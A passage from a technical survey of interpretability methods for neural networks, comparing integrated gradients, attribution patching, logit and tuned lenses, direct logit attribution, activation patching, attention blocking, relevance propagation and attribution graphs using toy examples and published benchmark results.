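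The theorem doesn't cover erasure with IG's own reference state, because the range of changes would then include the reference. But min(1, *u* + *v*) and *uv* show that equal attributions can mislead there too. The theorem also doesn't rule out answering more restricted questions. If the model is linear, the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly, and for sufficiently small changes the gradient is enough. For larger changes, one can query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output's steepness is at most 1, about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to test whether a 5% change in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. The test would have over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. Residual erasure also queries the model directly, and each run gives an exact answer to one narrow question.

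*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions when the inputs are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. For both small functions above, treating *u* and *v* as one group gives a score of 1, which is how much erasing both changes the output.

### Estimating an intervention from one gradient

Direct queries become expensive when the parts are small. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron values in Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and patching each one would take a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass. Let *z* be a component's value in the ordinary run, δ the difference between that value and its replacement, and *M* the output being measured. The estimate is

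$$M(z + \delta) - M(z) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla M(z)$$

This is IG with a single step, taken at the actual state with the sign reversed. For the two small functions, it exactly predicts the effect of erasing one input, because the gradient is 0 for min(1, *u* + *v*) and 1 for *uv*. Computing the integral more accurately would make the prediction worse, since IG's path moves both inputs at once. The integral is guaranteed to match the effect of patching one component only when that component moves alone, as in Sequential IG.

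Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which a single gradient can miss an important component. The first is saturation. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, its gradient is close to zero, even if the replacement would change the weight completely. The second is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose these effects are +10 and −9, which total +1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the total becomes 0.1, and an important component falls far down the ranking.

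Their improved method, AtP\*, deals with saturation by recomputing the softmax exactly for changed queries and keys and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. It also blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute estimates to disrupt cancellations. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, ordinary attribution patching found important components with less compute than the alternatives tested, and AtP\* improved on it. But these tests used neurons and parts of attention heads. For whole layers, Kramár and colleagues are less confident in the approximation and suggest normal patching, because the effects of larger changes tend to be less linear. The same doubt applies to attribution maps, because they deal with whole states.

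Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of the errors. They found that most of the error comes from the response of the network above the component, not from the component's own nonlinearity. Their correction adds a term for the curvature of that response:

$$\delta \cdot \nabla M(z) + \tfrac{1}{2} \, \delta^\top H \delta$$

Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *M*. A multi-step version splits the change into smaller pieces. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. IG here moves one attention head at a time. GIM, Edin and colleagues' method, modifies the backward pass to estimate the effect of changing several components together.

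| Model and task | Attribution patching | IG, 10 steps | Curvature correction, 5 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 24.8% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 17.3% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% | 77.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 63.9% | 64.4% | 75.1% |
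| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | Too costly | 3.5% | 30.6% |

IG removes most of the error in some rows and little of it in others. The small reductions are surprising, because the integral for a single component should converge to the exact effect as the number of steps grows. For names in Pythia-410M, the error was still 18.8% at about 40 steps. Coarse steps alone therefore probably don't explain the error, and the estimates and the patching runs may have measured slightly different changes.

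### Testing whole circuits

Researchers often want to find a circuit, the subset of components and connections that a model needs for a task. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each connection by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient of a measure of the model's output, taken at the receiving component's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna et al., 2024) points out that if the measure is the KL divergence from the model's normal output, every connection scores zero, because the divergence is at its minimum in the normal run and its gradient there is zero. The paper's method, EAP-IG, accumulates gradients over blends of the original and contrasting inputs, where the gradient isn't zero.

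Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods. It keeps the highest-scoring connections and replaces everything else with values from a contrasting prompt. Let *m* be the difference in logits between the original and contrasting answers. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

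where ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. The benchmark measures *f* at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and averages its distance from 1 over these sizes. Lower distances are better. The last column of the table is a separate test, on a network that Mueller and colleagues trained to implement a known circuit. It gives the probability that a connection inside the circuit scores higher than one outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

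| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, harder science questions | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | Not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

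EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average across the benchmark. Its advantage over a single gradient was large for Qwen but absent for GPT-2 and for Llama's science questions. The version that blends activations, which is the closest to layer IG, did best on the known circuit but worst of the three gradient methods on the science questions.

The most surprising result is for exact patching, which measures each single effect without approximation but still did badly on Qwen and the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, which may explain part of the result. They also note that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together, the same problem as in min(1, *u* + *v*). That problem can't fully explain the poor results, because a method that learns which connections to keep by considering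 many at once wasn't the best either.

EAP's distance on GPT-2 was much worse when it replaced activations with averages, as residual erasure does with states, than when it used contrasting prompts (0.29 against 0.03). This comparison favours contrasting prompts because the benchmark also uses them for the evaluation. On the known circuit, averages did slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.73.

Edin and colleagues later reported the best results on the benchmark's circuit track with GIM. Yet Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching at predicting the effect of patching one head on 12 of 13 tasks. These results are compatible, since a method designed to predict the effects of changes made together should sometimes be wrong about single changes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, combining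 several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well.

### Tests closer to attribution maps

Few of these experiments score whole layers. In *LAYA*, Vessio (2025) scored the layers of image classifiers with an added output module that receives each layer's state as a separate input. Vessio compared each layer's IG score, with zeros as the reference, to the drop in confidence when that layer was removed from the module's input. The average rank correlation was 0.89 for a network with three hidden layers, 0.91 for one with three convolutional stages and 0.43 for a vision transformer with 12 blocks. Gradient times activation did about equally well, at 0.90, 0.90 and 0.42.

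Each of the two high correlations is based on a ranking of only three layers. Prediction is also easier in this setting than in a language model, because hiding one layer from the output module leaves the other layers' states unchanged, so they can't compensate. A correlation of 0.43 under these conditions is not encouraging for deeper networks.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested attributions to the input tokens of Gemma-2b, fine-tuned to classify text. They masked the highest-ranked tokens, had another language model fill the gaps with fluent text, and increased the masking until the classification flipped or half the tokens were masked. A better ranking should require less masking. With one of the three gap-filling models, erasure's ranking required masking 35.5% of the tokens on average in film-review sentences, compared with 45.7% for IG and 44.6% for a random ranking. On longer film reviews,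 the figures were 32.7%, 43.3% and 43.8%. IG did about as well as the random ranking, but this was a coarse version of the method, with only five steps from a reference of zeros.

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes a known circuit against which attributions can be checked, but the check covers connections between components, not maps of layers and positions, so a good score doesn't show that the columns of an erasure map end at the right layer. To test that, one could train a network to read a particular token at a particular layer, confirm that it does, and see where the token's column ends. The small arithmetic models of Csordás and colleagues can't serve as this test, because the maps themselves were the evidence for how those models work.

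## How other attribution methods answer the same question

Until someone tests attribution maps on a network whose reading layers are known, the best check is to repeat the measurement with a method that fails for different reasons. Some methods decode a prediction from each state, some intervene on the network, and some pass credit backwards from the answer. Few measure exactly the same thing as integrated gradients (IG) or residual erasure, so two methods can give different results without either being wrong.

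### Reading a prediction from a state

The logit lens, which applies the model's output step to intermediate states, needs only one ordinary run, so it takes very little compute. But it depends on intermediate states using the same coordinates as the final one, and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found several models where they don't. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers is often the token the model read at that position.

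They also compared the lens's average prediction at each layer with the model's average final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models, the smallest and largest they compared, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

An answer that becomes readable only at layer 25 may therefore have been present all along. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers can also overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the method correlational because it doesn't test whether later layers use the information it finds.

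The tuned lens corrects the coordinates with a trained matrix $A_l$ and vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h + b_l)$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. Belrose and colleagues trained on about 66 million tokens over 250 steps. The tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens in every model family they tried, with far less bias. They also found that removing the directions the lens relied on most tended to disproportionately affect the model's own output.

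But training the lens to match the final output creates a new problem for studying depth. Suppose again that A starts at 1 in half the data and at 3 in the other half. After layer 1, B holds 1 or 3, and the final outputs are 1 and 9. The straight line 4*b* − 3 fits both cases exactly. At the embedding, B is always 0, so a lens trained on squared error can do no better than predict the average output, 5.

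| State at B when A starts at 3 | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 5 |
| After layer 1 | 3 | 9 |
| After layer 2 | 9 | 9 |

The tuned lens gives the answer before the network has squared anything, though with more possible inputs a straight line could only approximate the square. Curth and colleagues chose the plain logit lens for a related reason. They wanted to know how close a state is to one from which the answer can be read directly, not what it would become after further processing. The logit lens therefore tends to give too late an estimate of when the network computes an answer, and the tuned lens too early an estimate.

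Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from July 2026, replaces the trained correction with a measured one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it by averaging how a small change to a state at layer *l* affects the final states at the same and later positions:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t \qquad \text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

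Here $W_U$ is the output matrix and the average runs over positions in 1,000 prompts. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* confirmed in its own code that the two match exactly in that case, although the replication as a whole failed.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five while instructed to introspect, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The reading switched to the next token only in the final few layers. If such readings are right, the layers before the switch contain more than preliminary predictions of the next token, and a lens trained to match the next-token prediction would tend to miss this additional content. Even the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the model.

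### What the lenses find about depth

Gupta and colleagues, who used the tuned lens to get the layer numbers given earlier, describe a model as guessing first and refining the guess in later layers. They found that Pythia-6.9B's top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the final layer. Almost 80% of these early predictions changed before the output.

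The toy network suggests another explanation for the guessing. Where B holds nothing useful, the tuned lens falls back on the average output. On real text, it should likewise fall back on common words wherever a state contains little about what comes next. The early guesses may therefore come from the lens and not the model. Gupta and colleagues tested a related worry by cutting the weight of "the" in the lens's training by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers, so the imbalance in the training data can't be the whole explanation. But the plain logit lens gives mostly rare tokens in the same layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to its inability to decode early states, which is plausible but leaves the tuned lens as the only evidence that the model makes these early guesses.

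The same effect complicates their finding that easy tokens need fewer layers. At layer 10, the lens's top prediction was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. But a lens that defaults to common tokens will match the final prediction early whenever that token is common.

Their results for facts are less exposed to this problem because names are mostly rare. One-token answers first became the top prediction at around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama-3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer did so at about layer 25 in both. This difference disappeared when the models recalled a wrong fact, so a longer answer doesn't always require more layers.

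Their patching experiment, which moved a state from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice one, also served as a check on the lens. In three of the four models, the layer where the lens showed only valid options on top matched the layer where patching began to change the type of answer. The two layers differed in Llama-3-8B, partly because the lens ranked "neutral" near the top although only "positive" and "negative" were allowed.

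### Splitting the final logit among layers

Because the final state is a sum, direct logit attribution can multiply each layer's contribution by the answer token's output weights to get one term per layer. In the toy network, the terms are 0 for the embedding, 3 for layer 1 and 6 for layer 2, which add up to the output of 9.

These terms make layer 2 look twice as important as layer 1, although skipping layer 1 lowers the output by 9 and skipping layer 2 lowers it by only 6. Direct logit attribution credits layer 1 only with the 3 that remains at the end, and credits layer 2 with a full 6, even though layer 2 could not have produced that 6 without layer 1.

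Normalisation causes a further error. Let *r* be the final state, *c* a layer's contribution, *u* the answer token's output weights and *s*(·) the size by which normalisation divides. The attribution keeps *s* fixed at its value for the full state, whereas actually removing *c* from the final state changes it:

$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{c \cdot u}{s(r)} \qquad \text{direct effect}(c) = \frac{r \cdot u}{s(r)} - \frac{(r - c) \cdot u}{s(r - c)}$$

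In the earlier example with 3 and 4 in separate coordinates, the attribution for the 3 is 0.6, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.4. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. On average, it was 49% of the size of the true direct effect. When they fine-tuned the model to work without normalisation, the error fell to zero, though the model became slightly less accurate.

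Their result covers only the direct effect, so the toy network's problem would remain even in a model without normalisation. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains how it arises in practice. A later attention head may amplify or cancel what an earlier one wrote, and cancellation can even give the score the wrong sign. An early head's output may also favour the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it, and no linear correction can recover that effect.

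This omission biases comparisons between early and late layers. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) scored individual feed-forward units and attention channels in a 12-layer model built like GPT-2. The later half of the layers received about twice as much direct attribution as the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 highest-scoring components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, while removing the 16 highest-scoring from the earlier half changed 29%. Oskin notes that other models don't always show this pattern, but direct attributions that rise with depth are weak evidence that late layers matter more.

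The sign of the terms matters too. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. Oskin found that a prediction depended on 3,000 to 200,000 components when counted by absolute size, but only dozens when counted with signs. Maps of absolute IG values have the same weakness because they discard the sign. Within one model, the signed scores tracked the effect of deletion. Removing components with less than 5% of the credit caused a loss of about a third of a logit, and removing those with more than 15% caused a loss of over two logits.

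### IG-Lens

A logit isn't a probability, and softmax prevents the terms of direct logit attribution from adding up to one. Nguyen's IG-Lens, from June 2026, divides the probability itself among layers. Let *f*(*h*) be the answer token's probability according to the logit lens. The method picks some layers, starts from a reference state (the average state over the sequence) and moves in a straight line from each chosen state to the next. With $\Delta_j = h_j - h_{j-1}$ for the step to the *j*-th chosen state, the score is

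$$\text{IG}_j = \int_0^1 \nabla f(h_{j-1} + \alpha \Delta_j) \cdot \Delta_j \, d\alpha$$

By the same argument as for the completeness of IG, the integral equals the change in *f* from one end of the step to the other:

$$\text{IG}_j = f(h_j) - f(h_{j-1})$$

When we add up these differences, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the final probability minus the reference probability. In the toy network, which has no softmax, using the embedding as the reference gives scores of 3 and 6, the same as direct logit attribution.

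The proof also shows that the integral is unnecessary. Each score is the change in the logit lens's probability between two chosen layers, so subtracting one lens reading from the other gives the same number. Nguyen criticises the logit lens, saying that it is biased and that its readings sometimes fall with depth, but IG-Lens inherits all of the lens's errors. It does add a guarantee that the scores sum to the final probability minus the reference's probability.

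In Nguyen's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, answers "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The tokeniser splits "Hanoi" into two tokens. Here are the scores for four of the answer's tokens.

| Token | Up to layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
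| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

The layer-16 values for "is" and "H" are what remains of the sum. The word "capital", which appears in the question, is readable by layer 12, while most of the probability of both pieces of "Hanoi" appears in the last two layers. The scores depend on which layers are chosen, because each chosen layer is credited with all the change since the previous one. For example, if layer 15 were left out, layer 16 would get 0.780 for "anoi".

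It is odd that "anoi" becomes readable so late, since it should be easy to predict once the model has written "H" in a sentence about Vietnam's capital. Gupta and colleagues also found that the later tokens of a fact usually become readable at earlier layers than the first. However, they used different models and a different lens, and "anoi" is a single example. The logit lens may be unable to decode this word fragment until the last layer.

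IG-Lens also leaves out a state's effects through the layers above it. If layer 5 supplies a fact that layer 15 turns into the answer, IG-Lens gives layer 5 no credit for it. Nguyen acknowledges this as the trade-off for an exact sum and, both in the paper and on the code page, refers readers who want a layer's total effect to direct logit attribution. That advice is mistaken, because direct logit attribution leaves out the same indirect effects, whereas layer skipping includes them.

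Nguyen proposes to test the method by ablating layers and checking whether the ones where an answer becomes readable are also the ones whose removal hurts that answer most. This would be a good test, but the paper gives no results from it. The exact sum can't replace this test, because it would hold for any sequence of states.

### Patching one fact at a time

Residual erasure overwrites everything at a position, so its column stays high as long as anything there is still needed. Activation patching with a contrasting prompt can separate the facts held there. For example, suppose position A holds two numbers, 3 and 2. Layer 1 copies the 3 into position B, layer 2 squares it, and layer 3 fetches the 2 from A and multiplies the square by it, giving 18. The table shows how much the output changes when we intervene on A.

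| Intervention on A | At the embedding | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase both numbers (set to zero) | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Patch from a prompt with 1 instead of 3 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch from a prompt with 1 instead of 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The erasure column for this network is the same as for one that reads both numbers at layer 3, but patching shows that this network reads one number early and the other late. A real model could therefore have a staircase between facts stored at the same position, and an erasure map would not show it.

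Curth and colleagues measure the effect of restoring an original state with a recovery score. Let *d* be the lead, in logits, of the original answer over the new one:

$$\text{recovery} = \max\left(0, \; \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{changed}}}{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{changed}}}\right)$$

A score of 1 means that restoring one state brings back the original lead. When that happens at the last position before the final layer, information about the changed word has already reached that position, and no later layer brings in conflicting information about it. Recovery at a position between the changed word and the last position shows that the information passes through there. An erasure map may show a high value at such a position, but it doesn't show which information is passing through.

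However, the result is narrower, because whatever the two prompts share stays in place. Curth and colleagues could also use only stories in which changing the word changed the model's top prediction, because otherwise there is no lead to recover. Their maps therefore describe only those cases. Because the method needs one run per position and layer, they used only 30 stories for each setting.

### Blocking attention between positions

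Erasure and patching locate information, but one has to infer from the end of a column when another position read it. Attention blocking, or attention knockout, directly tests whether one position reads from another at a given layer. It sets the attention score from the first position to the second to minus infinity before the softmax, so the first gets nothing directly from the second at that layer. In the toy network, layer 2 has no attention to block, and blocking B's attention to A at layer 1 lowers the output from 9 to 0.

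In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) applied the method to about 1,200 prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", all of which the model completed correctly. They stopped the last position from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words, over windows of nine layers in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers.

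So these models process different parts of a short factual prompt at different depths, first the relation and then the subject. Swapping their positions in the sentence did not change this order. This is a small version of the staircase pattern missing from the arithmetic maps, though in older models and on a different task.

Geva and colleagues combined blocking with the logit lens to find out what information reached the last position. In those layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-ranked tokens at the end of the subject were associated with it. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The researchers removed the contributions of attention and MLPs at that position in turn and found that the early MLPs supply most of these associations, whereas an erasure map would show only that the position matters.

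The windows are necessary because models spread the transfer over several layers, so blocking one layer leaves the others open. Biran and colleagues used windows for the same reason when they confirmed that information about the first fact in a two-hop question reaches the last position. But a window of nine layers out of 48 can't give an exact depth, and blocking the direct route doesn't stop information that travels through a third position.

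Blocking also makes softmax move the blocked weight to other positions, so the answer may suffer because the head now attends too much to those positions. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examines how a model chooses between options that each have a marker, a name and a description. To control for this side effect, it also blocks other kinds of route in the same layers. If blocking the markers from the names changes the choice but blocking them from the question does not, general disruption is an unlikely cause.

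### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. If unit *i* contributes $z_{ij}$ to the sum at unit *j*, the basic rule gives it a proportional share of *j*'s relevance:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

The shares for each *j* add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same at every layer. This conservation rule plays the same role as completeness in IG, but LRP needs only one backward pass and no explicit reference state.

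In the toy network, B starts with a relevance of 9 at the output. Layer 2 formed B's value of 9 by adding 6 to the 3 already there, so 6 units of relevance go back through the MLP and 3 through the stream. Both lead to B after layer 1, which gets all 9. B's whole value at that point came from A through attention, so at the embedding A gets 9 and B gets nothing. The map is identical to the one for IG on states and can't rank layers either, because every layer's total is 9. If we instead count the relevance that passes through each layer's contribution, layer 1 gets 9 and layer 2 gets 6, the same as for layer skipping.

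The rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two contributions are 5 and −4.9, their sum is 0.1, and one unit of relevance becomes 50 for the first and −49 for the second. A common remedy adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the shares smaller but loses some relevance. According to Sarpong and Commey, this version is the same as gradient times input in ReLU networks without bias terms, so in those networks it has the same failures. Some rules give relevance to inputs that have no effect on the output. The survey lists LRP as implementation invariant under its standard rules, which is hard to reconcile with the two equivalent networks that Sundararajan and colleagues used as a counterexample.

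Transformers need additional rules, because attention multiplies weights by values and softmax isn't a sum. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors, as IG with a zero reference does for $x_1 x_2$. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses a linear approximation of softmax to give relevance to a model's components. The approximation's bias term absorbs some of this relevance. On 200 factual prompts, each layer lost about 2.3%, and late layers lost more than early ones. The method explains logits rather than probabilities, because the gradient of the final softmax vanishes when the model is confident. The paper also compares its ranking with exact patching on a sample of components, which is needed because conservation doesn't show that the ranking is correct.

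### Graphs of learned features

Attribution graphs are meant to identify intermediate results and show how the model uses them, which none of the methods above does. *J-Space* (2026) mentions the best-known example, Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced hidden multi-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of features that are each active on only a small part of all text, so people can label many of them by looking at examples. For a given prompt, they then hold the attention weights and the normalisation at their values from the actual run. This makes the effect of one feature on another linear, and the input to each feature splits exactly into contributions from earlier ones. Separate error nodes account for whatever the replacement gets wrong.

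A graph of the toy network would have two routes from A to the output. One carries 3 units along the stream, and the other carries 6 through a squaring feature. Direct logit attribution gives the same two numbers, but only the graph has an arrow from A to the feature, showing that the feature depends on A.

For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's graph had features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". Replacing them with features for California made the model answer "Sacramento". This is direct evidence that a large model can build on a partial result without writing it out. It doesn't show how often this happens, or that it happens in the upper half of the network.

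Training the replacement takes far more compute than any other method here, and it must be repeated for each model. The result also describes the network only indirectly, through the replacement. Oskin objects that a fitted explainer is a second model, which one has to understand before it can explain the first. Because the graph takes attention weights as given, it also can't explain why the model read from "Dallas".

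### Choosing a pair of methods

In the table, *T* is the number of positions, *L* the number of layers and *m* the number of steps on the path.

| Method | Object scored | Question answered | Additive? | Needs a reference? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG on states | State | How does the output divide among positions at this depth? | Across positions | Yes | *m* × *L* forward and backward passes |
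| Residual erasure | State | Do later layers still need anything from this position? | No | Yes, an average state | *T* × *L* partial runs |
| Layer skipping | Layer contribution | What does the output lose without this layer? | No | No, removes the contribution | *L* runs |
| Logit lens | State | Can the output step read the answer here? | No | No | One run |
| Tuned lens | State | Can a trained linear correction predict the output from here? | No | No | One run, after training |
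| Direct logit attribution | Layer contribution | How much does this layer write directly towards the answer? | Across layers, in logits | No | One run |
| IG-Lens | Change between chosen states | How much more readable is the answer than at the last chosen layer? | Across layers, in probability | Yes | One run |
| Patching with a contrasting prompt | State | Do later layers still need this particular fact from here? | No | Yes, a second prompt | *T* × *L* partial runs |
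| Attention blocking | Route between positions | Does this position read from that one in these layers? | No | No | One run per route and window |
| Relevance propagation | State or component | How does the output divide among the parts at this depth? | Within a layer, nearly | No | One forward and one backward pass |
| Attribution graphs | Learned features and links | Which intermediate results lead to the answer? | At each node, with error terms | No | Training a replacement, then many backward passes |

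Conductance resembles IG on states but follows the path the network itself produces. Attribution patching is a cheap estimate of patching.

Residual erasure is a sensible first test of how long an answer depends on "France", because it needs no second prompt and covers everything at the position. If the column ends at layer 20, blocking attention to "France" in a window just below layer 20 should hurt the answer, and blocking it above should not. If neither block hurts the answer, the information probably travels through another position. Patching from "Italy" then shows whether the country's identity leaves the position at the same depth as everything else.

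Layer skipping and direct logit attribution are complementary measures of a layer's importance. Skipping layer 1 of the toy network lowers the output by 9. Its direct share is 3, so the other 6 comes from its effect on layer 2. For layer 2 both numbers are 6, because no later layer depends on it. The comparison is less exact in a real model, because normalisation distorts the direct share and other layers may compensate for the skipped one.

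IG and relevance propagation both divide a fixed total among positions, so they are less independent than they look, and their agreement is weak evidence that the answer depends on any of those positions. Pairing either one with erasure is more informative. If two positions each have a large share but erasing either one alone changes nothing, they may hold the same information, and the next step is to erase them together.

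To test whether the upper layers still compute anything after the model has read the question, one can block the last position's attention to the question from some layer upwards, then apply the logit lens and the tuned lens to the state where the block begins. If the model still answers correctly but neither lens can read the answer there, the remaining layers probably computed part of it, as layer 2 does in the toy network. If only the tuned lens can read the answer, the result is harder to interpret, because the remaining layers may only be converting a finished answer into the right format, or the tuned lens may have learned to do their last step. Mamidanna and colleagues used a similar design in their experiment on short sums.
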